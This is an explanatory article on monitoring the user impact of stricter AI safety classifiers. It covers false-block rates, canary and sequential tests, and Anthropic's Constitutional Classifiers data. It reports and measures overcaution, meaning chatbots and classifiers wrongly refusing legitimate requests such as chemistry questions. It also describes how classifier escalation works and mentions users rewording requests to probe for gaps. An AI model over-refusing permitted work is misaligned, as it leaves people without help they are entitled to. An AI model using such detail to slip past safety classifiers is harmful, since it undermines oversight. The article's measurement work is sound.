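# Monitoring error rates, task completion and user complaints as safety controls are tightened on a live AI system

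## What a stricter safety control can do to users, and how it is measured

A safety control, also called a guardrail, is any mechanism that blocks, reroutes or limits what an AI system does to prevent harm. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents often change these controls while people are using the product. A stricter control stops more harmful activity, but it also stops some ordinary work. Operators therefore monitor error rates, task completion and complaints as a change rolls out, and use them to decide whether to continue, pause or reverse it.

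A hospital pharmacist might ask an AI assistant to look up the toxic dose of a heart drug, compare it with the ward's dosing sheet and write any discrepancy into a shared file. If the account has sent too much that hour, a usage limit can block the request before any model processes it. If the request gets past that limit, a classifier, a smaller automated model that judges whether a request, an output or an action falls in a blocked category, may flag the words "toxic dose". The product can then refuse the request or use a fallback, sending it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a fallback, which sends biology questions flagged by a classifier on Claude Fable 5 to another model, Opus 5.

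If the request passes, a control can still act on the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the answer alongside the question, in small batches as the model writes. A single flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The last place a control can act is on a tool action, a step the assistant takes in other software. A control may block the edit to the shared file even after it let both the question and the answer through.

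The damage depends on where the control acts. Refusing the pharmacist's question is a false block, meaning that the control stops or reroutes a legitimate request or action. A fallback is a milder false block, but if the product does not announce the switch, the pharmacist gets a weaker answer and has no reason to distrust it. Every check takes some time, so the control can delay even people whom it never stops. The control can also crash or time out, and the product may then return an error. Blocking a file edit happens late, after the assistant has done most of the work, and leaves the pharmacist with a half-finished job that may not seem worth rescuing.

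A false block can also offend users. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health, reports that users felt frustrated, insulted and surveilled when a model misread their intent as risky. One user was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice.

### The measures and their blind spots

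No single number covers all the effects a stricter safety control can have on users. Most of the usual measures are fractions, and much of the confusion about them comes from not stating the denominator.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate | Requests that end in an error code, a timeout, or an empty or wrong response | All requests received | A refusal sent as a normal response can pass for a success |
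| Block rate or fallback rate | Requests that the control stops, or sends to a weaker model | All requests the control checks | Right and wrong blocks look the same |
| False-block rate | Legitimate requests that the control stops or reroutes | All legitimate requests | Rests on the judgement of reviewers, who see only a sample |
| Task completion rate | Tasks that pass a stated test of the user's goal | All tasks begun | Leaves out tasks that people have stopped trying |
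| Retry rate | Blocked requests that the same user repeats or rewords within a set time | All blocked requests | People probing the control for gaps do the same |
| Abandonment rate | Sessions with no further message after a block | All sessions with a block | Some people leave because they have what they need |
| Added latency | Response time with the control, minus response time without it | None; the operator reads the difference at the median and among the slowest 1% | An average hides a slow minority |
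| Complaint rate | Reports of a problem | Each thousand sessions, or each thousand blocked sessions | People who leave quietly do not appear |
| Appeal rate | Blocks that users contest | All blocks | Users who never learn of a fallback cannot contest it |

Most operators already measure the system error rate, but it may not change when a control becomes too strict. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide to running large services, lists three kinds of failure: explicit ones, such as a server error code; implicit ones, such as a success code with the wrong content; and failures by policy, such as a reply that takes longer than the promised one second. Wrongly refusing a legitimate request is an implicit failure, so software that counts only error codes will log it as a success.

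Latency figures can make a stricter control look better than it is. Google advises measuring the latency of failed requests separately from that of successful ones, because failures that return quickly distort the overall figure. Quick refusals can distort it too, so a control that rejects more requests before they reach the model may make the average response look faster. Averages also hide slow responses. In Google's example, a service that averages 100 milliseconds may still take five seconds to answer 1% of requests. This matters for layered controls such as the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, in which a lightweight first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more compute. Any delay from the classifier would affect only that traffic.

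Task completion is the measure closest to what users care about, but it is the hardest to define. For a coding task, the test might be that the program runs and passes its checks. For the pharmacist, it might be that the file exists and lists the right discrepancies. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot that compared chat transcripts with participants' own notes on the outcome, describes a person who sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The person reported only in the note that about a tenth of the material was inaccurate. Message counts did not reveal the problem either. In that pilot, 61.5% of all conversations and 80% of those about coding had at least one follow-up.

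Because follow-ups are so common, a retry rate should be compared with the rate among similar users on the old control. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) classes a reworded request as negative feedback on the previous answer, though its title describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". After a block, a reworded request may come from a frustrated pharmacist or from someone testing which phrasing gets past the classifier, so an operator has to read some of these requests to tell which.

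Abandonment can overstate failure, because satisfied users also leave. In web search, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports that human labellers judged 53.2% of 1,895 queries with no clicks to be successful. The answer was often already on the results page. Chat differs from search, but a chatbot user who reads a good answer and closes the window leaves much the same logs as one who gives up.

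The best evidence on how refusals themselves affect users comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which used two public collections of chatbot conversations. The study relied on the randomness in how language models produce text. Given near-identical prompts, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so who gets a refusal depends largely on chance. A direct comparison of all refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who ask risky questions may differ in persistence from people who ask for recipes. Thirteen pairings of a model with a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

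One of those six, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a positive estimate, with 8 points more users carrying on after a refusal, though the margin of error included zero. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the refused request. The measure counted any further message as carrying on, so a user who kept rewording the same request counted as retained. Retries and abandonment therefore belong on the same chart. The size of the effect should not be applied to a new product, because some of the models are as old as the first GPT-4 and the study covers refusals in general, not the effect of tightening a separate control. It also measures only whether users send another message, not whether they cancel their accounts.

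Complaints arrive late and from a minority of users, but they can describe damage that nobody built a measure for. The complaint rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a product has a million sessions in a day, 500 of them include a block, and 20 of those blocked users complain. That is 0.02 complaints per thousand sessions, but 40 per thousand blocked sessions. Silence is weak evidence of satisfaction, because a frustrated user may give up without filling in a complaint form. One participant in the *MonitrLLM* pilot said a long coding session ended because it "felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting".

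### Block rate, false-block rate and rare harm

People most often confuse the block rate with the false-block rate. For example, a product might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the control catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the other 999,990, or about 500, the day's log will hold about 509 blocks.

- Block rate: 509 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.051%.
- False-block rate: 500 ÷ 999,990, or 0.05%.
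- Precision, the share of blocks that are correct: 9 ÷ 509, or about 1.8%.

The block rate and the false-block rate nearly coincide here because nearly all the traffic is legitimate. The block rate, which is easier to measure, can therefore serve as a ceiling on the false-block rate, but it is a poor measure of change. If attackers send 2,000 harmful requests the next day and the control still catches nine in ten, the log will show about 2,300 blocks. The block rate will have more than quadrupled, though legitimate users are no worse off. If the attack then subsides in the same week that a stricter version doubles the false blocks to 1,000, the total will fall to about 1,009 blocks, and an operator who watches only that total will think things have improved.

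Published figures need the same care. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their classifier on live traffic, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. This block rate puts an upper limit on how many legitimate queries the classifier could have stopped, but it does not show how many of the refused queries were legitimate.

To estimate the false-block rate, someone has to read a random sample of blocked requests and decide which were legitimate. The operator multiplies the total number of blocks by the legitimate share of the sample, then divides by the number of legitimate requests. If reviewers read 200 of the 509 blocked requests and find that 196 were legitimate, the estimate is 98% of 509, or about 499 false blocks, which gives a false-block rate of 0.05%.

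The reviewers need written instructions on borderline cases, above all on the safety margin, which is the band of probably benign requests that a control blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic says its biology classifier has such a band. These blocks are intended, but the user still loses the answer, so they belong in the false-block rate, perhaps with a separate count of how many were deliberate. Reviewing blocked requests doesn't measure misses, the harmful requests that the control lets through. In the example, there is one miss among 999,491 allowed requests, and no sample of practical size would reliably find it, so operators estimate misses by testing the control with deliberate attacks.

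The false-block rate also depends on whether it is counted per request, per session or per job. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.05% per request means that roughly 1% of 20-request sessions contain a false block. For an agent that takes 200 actions in one job, the same rate per action would interrupt about 9.5% of jobs. Real errors cluster among certain users, such as a toxicologist who asks toxicology questions all day, so false blocks affect fewer sessions than this calculation implies but hit the affected users more often.

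Precision is low in the example because harm is rare, and it doesn't show that the classifier is bad. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explained the same problem in computer security, using the example of a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions. If the detector catches both intrusions but also raises 100 false alarms a day, only 2 of its 102 alarms are real, or about 2%. Catching more intrusions barely helps because there are so few to catch. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

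Test-set scores hide this because test sets contain a much larger share of harmful text than real traffic does. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision measured on equal parts harmful and harmless text overstates the precision moderators will see in practice, and recalculates it for traffic that is 1%, 5% or 10% harmful. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a comparison on real user traffic, of which probably a few percent was harmful. A broad classifier reached 11.4% precision on that traffic, and a narrower one reached 77.7%. Broad classifiers like the first score well on test sets with a large share of harmful text.

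A control can be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are wrong, because a harmful request can do far more damage than a false block. In the example, the control makes 500 false blocks to stop 9 harmful requests, or about 56 for each. It is worth having if a harmful request does more than 56 times the damage of a false block. A request that might help someone make a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, and a fallback makes it even easier to meet, since the user still gets some answer. Anthropic gives this reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users. The same ratio would be absurd for mildly rude text.

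Axelsson's security officer had to investigate every alarm, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring if only 2% of alarms were real. An automatic block doesn't need a person to investigate it, so the burden of false alarms falls on users instead of the operator's staff.

When an operator tightens an existing control, the relevant ratio is the number of extra false blocks per extra harmful request caught. Suppose the old version caught 8 of the 10 harmful requests with 200 false blocks, and the new one catches 9 with 500. The change adds 300 false blocks to catch one more harmful request, far more than the new version's overall average of about 56 per catch. An average across all users can also hide a larger effect on some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's classifiers, found that a control against chemical-weapons content raised refusals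 by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, and that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. An operator therefore needs the false-block rate for chemists as well as for all users.

### Stages of a rollout

A stricter control usually reaches users in stages. The operator first replays recorded traffic through it, then runs it in shadow mode, where it records its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. Staff get it next, followed by a canary, a small share of traffic that the operator compares with similar traffic still on the old version. The operator then extends the control to larger shares of traffic and finally to everyone. Replay and shadow mode can supply a block rate and, with review, a false-block rate, but not retries, abandonment or task completion, because the control has not yet affected any users. The operator can track those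 from the canary onward, provided it measures the two groups separately. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a fault that breaks 20% of requests in a 5% canary, which raises the error rate of the whole service by only one percentage point and can pass for ordinary noise.

The "guardrail metrics" used in such comparisons are measurements, not safety controls. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* defines a guardrail metric as one that nobody expects to improve, but for which the company wants evidence that it has not worsened by more than a set margin. When an operator tightens a safety control, task completion is a natural guardrail metric. A report that "all guardrails passed" then means that users finished about as many tasks as before. It does not show whether the control stopped anything harmful.

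## Netflix's canary tests: telling a real decline from noise

To find out whether users still finish about as many tasks as before, an operator needs two groups to compare and a rule for how large a difference matters. Netflix has published a detailed method for this. The company was testing new versions of its video app rather than a safety control, but it also worried that a change could pass internal tests and still make the service worse for real users.

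*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the tests work. Netflix gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and keeps a comparison group on the existing one. Software compares the two groups continuously. One of the main measures is play delay, the time between pressing play and the video starting. Netflix compares the whole spread of delays, not only the average, because people with slow connections wait longest and are already the most likely to cancel.

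In the paper's first example, a change to the app lengthened play delay, and the test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds, well before Netflix could tell how large the increase was. At 100 seconds, the estimated rise in median delay still ranged from 11 to 255 milliseconds. In the second example, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices. A video that never starts has no play delay, so Netflix also counts successful starts, and the test detected the drop in 11.08 seconds. The company's older tests, designed to run once on a fixed amount of data, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

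Those times depend on Netflix's enormous traffic, and Lindon and colleagues, who designed the method, chose the examples. They note that problems on rarely used devices take longer to detect. A stricter safety control can be even harder to assess, because it may affect only a fraction of 1% of sessions.

### Comparing groups at the same time

A simple comparison of task completion before and after a change can easily mislead. Suppose users of a chatbot complete 80% of their tasks on weekdays and 77% at weekends, when they ask for different things. If the operator tightens a control on Saturday morning, completion will be three points lower over the weekend even if the control does no harm. If the operator tightens it on Monday morning, the usual weekday recovery could hide a real three-point fall.

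Google calls before-and-after evaluation risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measure. Comparing full weeks removes weekend effects but leaves more time for something else to change, such as the model, the price or the kind of people signing up.

Running both versions during the same hours solves most of this, because subtracting one group's completion rate from the other's removes anything that affects both equally. If the new control is harmless, the weekend lowers completion to 77% in both groups and the difference is zero. If the control lowers completion by another three points, the group that has it falls to 74% while the other stays at 77%.

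The groups also need to contain similar people. If the operator tried the stricter control on volunteers, or in one country, the two groups might have differed before the test began. Random assignment spreads toxicologists, beginners and heavy users roughly evenly across both groups, along with any traits nobody recorded. Any difference in results then comes from the control or from chance, and a statistical test can estimate how much chance probably contributed.

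Assigning whole users to a version is usually better than assigning single requests. Otherwise a blocked user could try again, reach the old version and finish the task, which would make the block look harmless. Google describes a similar problem, where a canary's response changes the user's next request and that request goes to the comparison group.

Comparing the two groups can't reveal damage that both share, even with good random assignment. If the new classifier overloads a server that both groups use, everyone's responses slow down and the difference between the groups stays near zero. Operators therefore also need absolute limits on errors and delays. They need to match the measurement period to the canary's length too, because a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour will include errors from before it began.

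### How many sessions a comparison needs

An operator can estimate in advance how much data will reveal a decline of a given size. For task completion, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of sessions in each group, p₁ is the completion rate under the old control and p₂ is the rate under the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

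The operator needs about 25,600 sessions per group to detect a fall in completion from 80% to 79%, but only about 1,100 to detect a fall to 75%. The formula squares the difference in completion, so detecting a decline half as large takes about four times as many sessions. It also treats sessions as independent. Thirty sessions from one person carry less information than one session from each of 30 people, so a product with many heavy users needs either more data than the formula suggests or an analysis that counts users instead of sessions.

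A safety control is hard to test with a canary because most sessions never trigger it. Suppose a new control affects 0.5% of sessions and cuts task completion in them from 80% to 40%. Completion across all sessions falls by only 0.2 percentage points, to 79.8%. Detecting that fall takes about 630,000 sessions per group. On a product with a million sessions a day, a 5% canary would need nearly two weeks to collect that many.

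The operator needs far fewer sessions if it compares only those the new control would flag. The new control runs in both groups, but in shadow mode in the comparison group. Among flagged sessions, the comparison is 80% against 40%, and the formula gives about 20 flagged sessions per group. At a flag rate of 0.5%, that means about 4,000 sessions per group, or roughly two hours of the same canary. The approximation is rough with so few flagged sessions, and a standard correction for small samples raises the requirement to about 28 per group. That means 5,600 sessions per group, which is less than a hundredth of 630,000.

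The saving is so large because the other 99.5% of sessions carry no information about the effect of a block and add only noise. If the operator is tightening an existing control, sessions that both the old and new versions would block are equally uninformative. The operator should run both versions in both groups and compare the groups only on sessions where the versions' decisions differ.

This comparison is fair only if the same rule selects sessions in both groups. A blocked user may reword a request several times and set off more flags, so later flags partly reflect the block. The operator should select each session by its first flag and track what happens after it. The share of sessions with a flag should also be about the same in both groups. If it is 0.5% in one and 0.7% in the other, the logging or the assignment has probably gone wrong.

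Some flagged requests will be harmful, so reviewers should remove those sessions from both groups before the comparison, without knowing which group each session came from. The operator also has to compare all sessions, to catch crashes and delays outside the flagged ones.

### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

An operator worried about harm will want to check the results every hour, or every minute. But an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once. Each further check increases the overall chance that random variation will trigger a false alarm.

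Ten independent tests would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. For ten checks of the same growing dataset, the figure is about 19%, because the data overlap. Doctors running clinical trials had the same problem, and Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson's two-page note with explaining it to them clearly.

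Checking the results of an ordinary test more often makes false alarms more likely. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between groups that did not differ, testing after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 comparisons and another in 57, while the test that Netflix now uses raised none. Netflix's engineers had been repeatedly running tests designed to be run once, hoping to catch faults early, and some then went looking for faults that did not exist.

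One remedy is to set the number of looks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With that threshold, detecting a fall from 80% to 79% requires at most about 37,500 sessions per group, up from 25,600. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the company uses tests of this general kind, and suggests choosing a method based on whether data arrive in batches or continuously and whether the operator can estimate the maximum sample size.

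Netflix wanted to look after every data point, so it uses a test that allows for unlimited looks from the start. For each group, the software calculates the share of videos that started within any given delay and draws a margin of error around it. It raises an alarm when the margins for the two groups stop overlapping at any delay. With n measurements, a margin that is valid for one look extends this far on either side:

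√[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]

In this formula, α is the accepted false-alarm rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin that Netflix uses is valid at every look:

0.85 × √[(ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]

With 10,000 measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points under the first formula and about 2.8 under the second, which allows for continuous checking. Narrowing the second margin to 1.4 points would take around 42,000 measurements. The wider margin mainly makes small declines harder to detect. A severe fault quickly separates the groups enough that even the wider margins don't overlap.

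Errors and complaints arrive as counts, and they need a different test. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, designed one for events such as crash reports and support calls. They applied it to call-centre volumes, where the aim was to abandon an experiment as soon as calls increased. With two groups of equal size and the simplest setting of their method, the evidence for a difference is:

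E = a! × b! × e^(a + b) ÷ (1 + (a + b)/2)^(a + b + 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of complaints so far in the two groups, and a! means a × (a − 1) × … × 1. E works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the groups differ. If they do not differ, the bets give no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at E = 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

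If the comparison group has made 100 complaints, this test raises an alarm when the group under the stricter control reaches 166. An ordinary test, run only once, would raise one at 130. Again, this test is slower to detect moderate increases, but it still detects a severe one early, such as 23 complaints against 5.

The test remains valid when the complaint rate rises and falls during the day, provided it would do so equally in both groups. But the test assumes that complaints arrive independently. One user who files five reports could trigger a false alarm, so counting each user once is safer. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard tests for repeated checking can also raise too many false alarms when each user contributes several measurements.

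Similar methods exist for task completion. Lindon and Malek provide tests for counts of successes and errors whose rates change over time. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform (2023)* describes intervals that require only the mean and variance of each measure. Adobe has built these intervals into its products.

### Requiring evidence that harm is small

All of these tests check for evidence of a difference, but an operator who wants to extend a control to more users needs evidence that any harm is acceptably small. A result of "no significant difference" does not provide this, because a test with very little data will nearly always give that result.

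A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin, the largest decline the operator will accept. The operator then calculates a confidence interval for the decline, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The control passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. The table illustrates this test with a margin of one percentage point, when the comparison group completes 80% of its tasks and the operator examines the results once.

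| Sessions per group | Completion under new control | 95% interval for the fall, in points | Ordinary test | One-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.0% | −1.5 to 3.5 | No significant difference | Not met |
| 60,000 | 79.7% | −0.2 to 0.8 | No significant difference | Met |
| 600,000 | 79.7% | 0.2 to 0.4 | Significant fall | Met |
| 60,000 | 78.8% | 0.7 to 1.7 | Significant fall | Not met |

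The first two rows have the same result on an ordinary test, but in the first the true fall could be as large as 3.5 points. In the third row, the control has almost certainly reduced completion, but by less than the operator had agreed to accept. The first and last rows both fail, but in the first the operator needs more data, while the last already has strong evidence of a decline, and more data may only confirm that it is too large.

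The sample-size formula still works if the operator replaces the difference in the denominator with the gap between the margin and the fall expected from the control. If the control is expected to cause no fall, showing that the true fall is below one point takes about 25,000 sessions per group. If the expected fall is half a point, the gap shrinks to half a point and the requirement rises to about 101,000. An operator should therefore expect a long test when the margin is tight and the control is known to cause a fall.

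Netflix's method includes a similar rule. The engineer sets a tolerance, and the test ends when it either detects a difference or shows with confidence that any difference is smaller than the tolerance. Without this rule, a test of two identical versions might never end.

The choice of sessions matters as much as the size of the margin. A control that affects 0.5% of sessions cannot lower overall completion by more than 0.4 points when the starting rate is 80%, even if every affected task fails. With enough data, it would always meet a one-point margin on all sessions. The operator needs a separate margin for flagged sessions, or for the groups most likely to trigger the control, such as chemists. That margin will have to be wider, because blocking people is expected to lower completion somewhat. The operator cannot derive its size from statistics, because it depends on how much harm the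 control prevents.

### Watching many measures at once

Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests 12 independent measures, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. Testing each at about 0.4% (5% divided by 12) keeps the overall rate at or below 5% but makes every test less sensitive. In Netflix's test, the 5% limit already covers all points in the spread of delays, so engineers can examine the median and the slowest starts without further correction.

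Non-inferiority margins have the opposite problem. If a control must meet the margin on every measure, adding measures makes a harmless control more likely to fail, without making it easier for a harmful one to pass. A harmless control with an 80% chance of meeting each of 12 margins has only about a 7% chance of meeting all of them if the measures are independent. Real measures tend to move together, which reduces the problem, but the operator still needs much more data or fewer measures.

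Google recommends ranking measures by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen. It also suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while the canary is small, and adding subtler measures as it grows. For a safety control, false blocks and task completion among flagged sessions belong near the top. Processor use belongs near the bottom because it can rise without making anyone worse off.

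### Users who disappear from the data

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if one loses more people than the other. Suppose an operator assigns 100,000 users to the old safety control and 100,000 to the new one, then finds data for everyone in the first group but only 97,000 in the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 900 between groups of this size. The app may have failed for the missing 3,000 before it could log anything. If 80% of the users with data in each group finished their tasks, the two versions would look equal, even though only 77.6% of the people assigned to the new control are known to have finished.

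Comparing the number of users in each group is one of the first checks to run. If the counts do not match what the operator assigned, the other results are unreliable until someone finds the cause.

Users who leave after being blocked create a similar problem, which can make a harmful safety control look beneficial. In a hypothetical test, each group has 1,000 users who attempt one task a week. The 900 who do ordinary work complete 82% of their tasks, and the 100 who do specialist work complete 62%, for an overall rate of 80%. In the first week, the new control blocks all the specialists in its group, and they stop using the product. In the second week, the remaining 900 users complete 738 tasks, so the group's completion rate rises to 82% even though it completes 62 fewer tasks a week than before the control.

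The operator can avoid this error by keeping everyone in the calculation. If the denominator remains 1,000, completion in the second week is 73.8%, and the decline is obvious. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) takes this approach, including every user who has entered the experiment and counting the outcome as zero for anyone who has not yet produced one. Some satisfied users also leave, but they should leave at about the same rate in both groups.

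Early counts can also mislead because some outcomes have not happened yet. They exaggerate the damage if a stricter control only delays a task, for example when a user has to reword a request and finishes the next day. They can also understate it if users put up with several blocks before they leave. Lindon and Kallus point out that the better version may depend on how long one waits, so they do not use continuous monitoring to declare an early winner. In many cases, they say, researchers may need to follow every user for a period fixed in advance. An operator can still stop a canary within minutes if it is clearly causing harm, but a good first hour is not enough to approve it.

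## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: counting blocks before enforcing them

Even a small canary blocks real users, but before enforcing a control, an operator can estimate how much it will block by running it on recorded conversations or in shadow mode on live traffic. Anthropic did both with its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

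Anthropic's published refusal rates for these classifiers fell from about 44% to 0.05% within a year. The improvement is large, but its exact size is hard to state because the figures cover different topics and traffic and use different units.

### The cost of each version

Anthropic trains the classifiers from a written list of forbidden and allowed topics, which it calls a constitution. A language model writes example questions and answers for each topic, and the classifiers learn from them. The researchers built the prototype to miss as little forbidden content as possible. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The prototype guarded a model for invited testers, so the 44% appears to be an estimate of how much of ordinary users' traffic it would have refused.

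The researchers then lengthened the list of allowed topics, adjusted the threshold (the score at which a classifier blocks) and switched to a smaller classifier model. In early experiments, they also reduced false blocks by training the next version on harmless topics that the previous one had refused too often. The improved classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when they covered the same weapons as the prototype. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a smaller figure that is probably due in part to the narrower subject.

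| Version | Published figure | Traffic and unit | Sample and period | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic, unit not stated | Not stated | Only on invited testers |
| Improved version, same weapons | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai traffic, unit not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| January 2025, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more refusals | Claude.ai conversations, Free and Pro users | 5,000 random conversations, dates not stated | No, tested on sampled conversations |
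| January 2026 | 0.05% flagged | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number not stated, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | No, shadow mode |

The January 2025 version also needed 23.7% more computation. The researchers estimated this from 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and Anthropic's prices, so it measures cost, not how long users waited. The average input was about 19,300 tokens (short pieces of text) and the average output about 600. Nearly all the text the classifiers read was therefore input, so a product with short questions and long answers could have a very different overhead.

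### What 5,000 conversations could show

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. In its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant. That result depends on whether the test treats the data as one sample or two.

The published error bars treat each system's refusal rate as a separate sample. Suppose Claude refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations without the classifiers and 119 with them. If these were two unrelated groups of conversations, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about −0.2 to 0.95 percentage points. This comparison would detect a true increase of 0.38 points only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 23,300 conversations per group, by the sample-size formula used for canaries.

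But the paper describes a single sample of 5,000 conversations. If the researchers ran the classifiers on answers Claude had already given without them, the classifiers could only add refusals. All 19 would then be extra blocks, and the 95% interval would be about 0.23% to 0.59%, which excludes zero. The calculation is less certain if Claude wrote new answers for the guarded system, because Claude's own refusals vary between attempts.

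Under either assumption, the sample supports the claim that the average increase was below one percentage point, but not that there was no increase. On a product with a million conversations a day, an increase of 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points would mean 2,300 to 5,900 extra blocks daily.

A random sample of this size also includes few conversations on specialist subjects. If 1% of conversations concern chemistry, the sample will include about 50 of them. Even if the classifiers blocked none of those 50, the true block rate for chemistry could be almost 6%. The researchers therefore tested chemistry separately, using 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused. The 95% interval for the extra blocks is roughly 2.3% to 4.5%, far above the average for all users.

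The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Exam questions are not a representative sample of what chemists ask, but professional chemists are more likely than most users to ask graduate-level questions.

### Enforcement and the 2026 figures

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was Anthropic's first model with these protections in force, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic acknowledged that the protections might still occasionally affect legitimate queries. To limit this, it aimed for a lower false-positive rate than in the version it had opened to public testing, and it exempted some customers with a legitimate need after vetting them by hand, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

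The same report shows that retraining a classifier can raise the rate of false blocks again. In a test of how quickly it could respond to new threats, Anthropic retrained a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in another hour or two. The false positive rate on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. An operator therefore needs to count blocks again after every retraining, including urgent ones.

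In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the successor system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month in shadow mode. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. Cunningham's paper defines the rate as a share of all queries, though, and the 87% comes from comparing it with the original system's 0.38%, which is a share of conversations. If a conversation contains eight queries and the flags are independent, 0.05% per query becomes about 0.4% per conversation, so the difference in units alone could account for the whole drop.

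In a better comparison from the paper, the researchers measured the older design and its successors on production queries. The "exchange classifier" in the table reads the question and answer together.

| System | Queries refused | Computation relative to last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 0.036% | 27.8% |
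| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, the refusal rate fell by about a third. The final system refused more queries than either of the intermediate ones, but it was also the hardest to misuse in Anthropic's tests. According to the appendix, all four rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, while according to the main text, the final system's rate comes from a month in shadow mode. If the rates come from different weeks, the comparison has the same weakness as any before-and-after test.

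The claimed 40-fold cut in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more than the last-generation system. Compared with the last generation, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The final system's first check takes little compute and uses numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer. When the check's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a more compute-intensive classifier instead of refusing it.

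In a million queries, the lightweight check would escalate about 55,000, and the system would finally flag about 500. If the check refused queries instead of escalating them, it would block all 55,000, most of them probably legitimate. The operator could raise its threshold so that it refused only 500, but it would then miss more harmful requests. Escalation lets the operator keep the threshold low because false alarms mostly use extra computing time, though users may also notice some delay.

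For escalated exchanges, the system combines both scores, giving 55% of the weight to the low-compute check and 45% to the high-compute one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tended to make different mistakes. If only one gives a harmless chemistry question a high score, the combined score may stay below the threshold. The low-compute check also averages its score over recent tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to cut off an answer.

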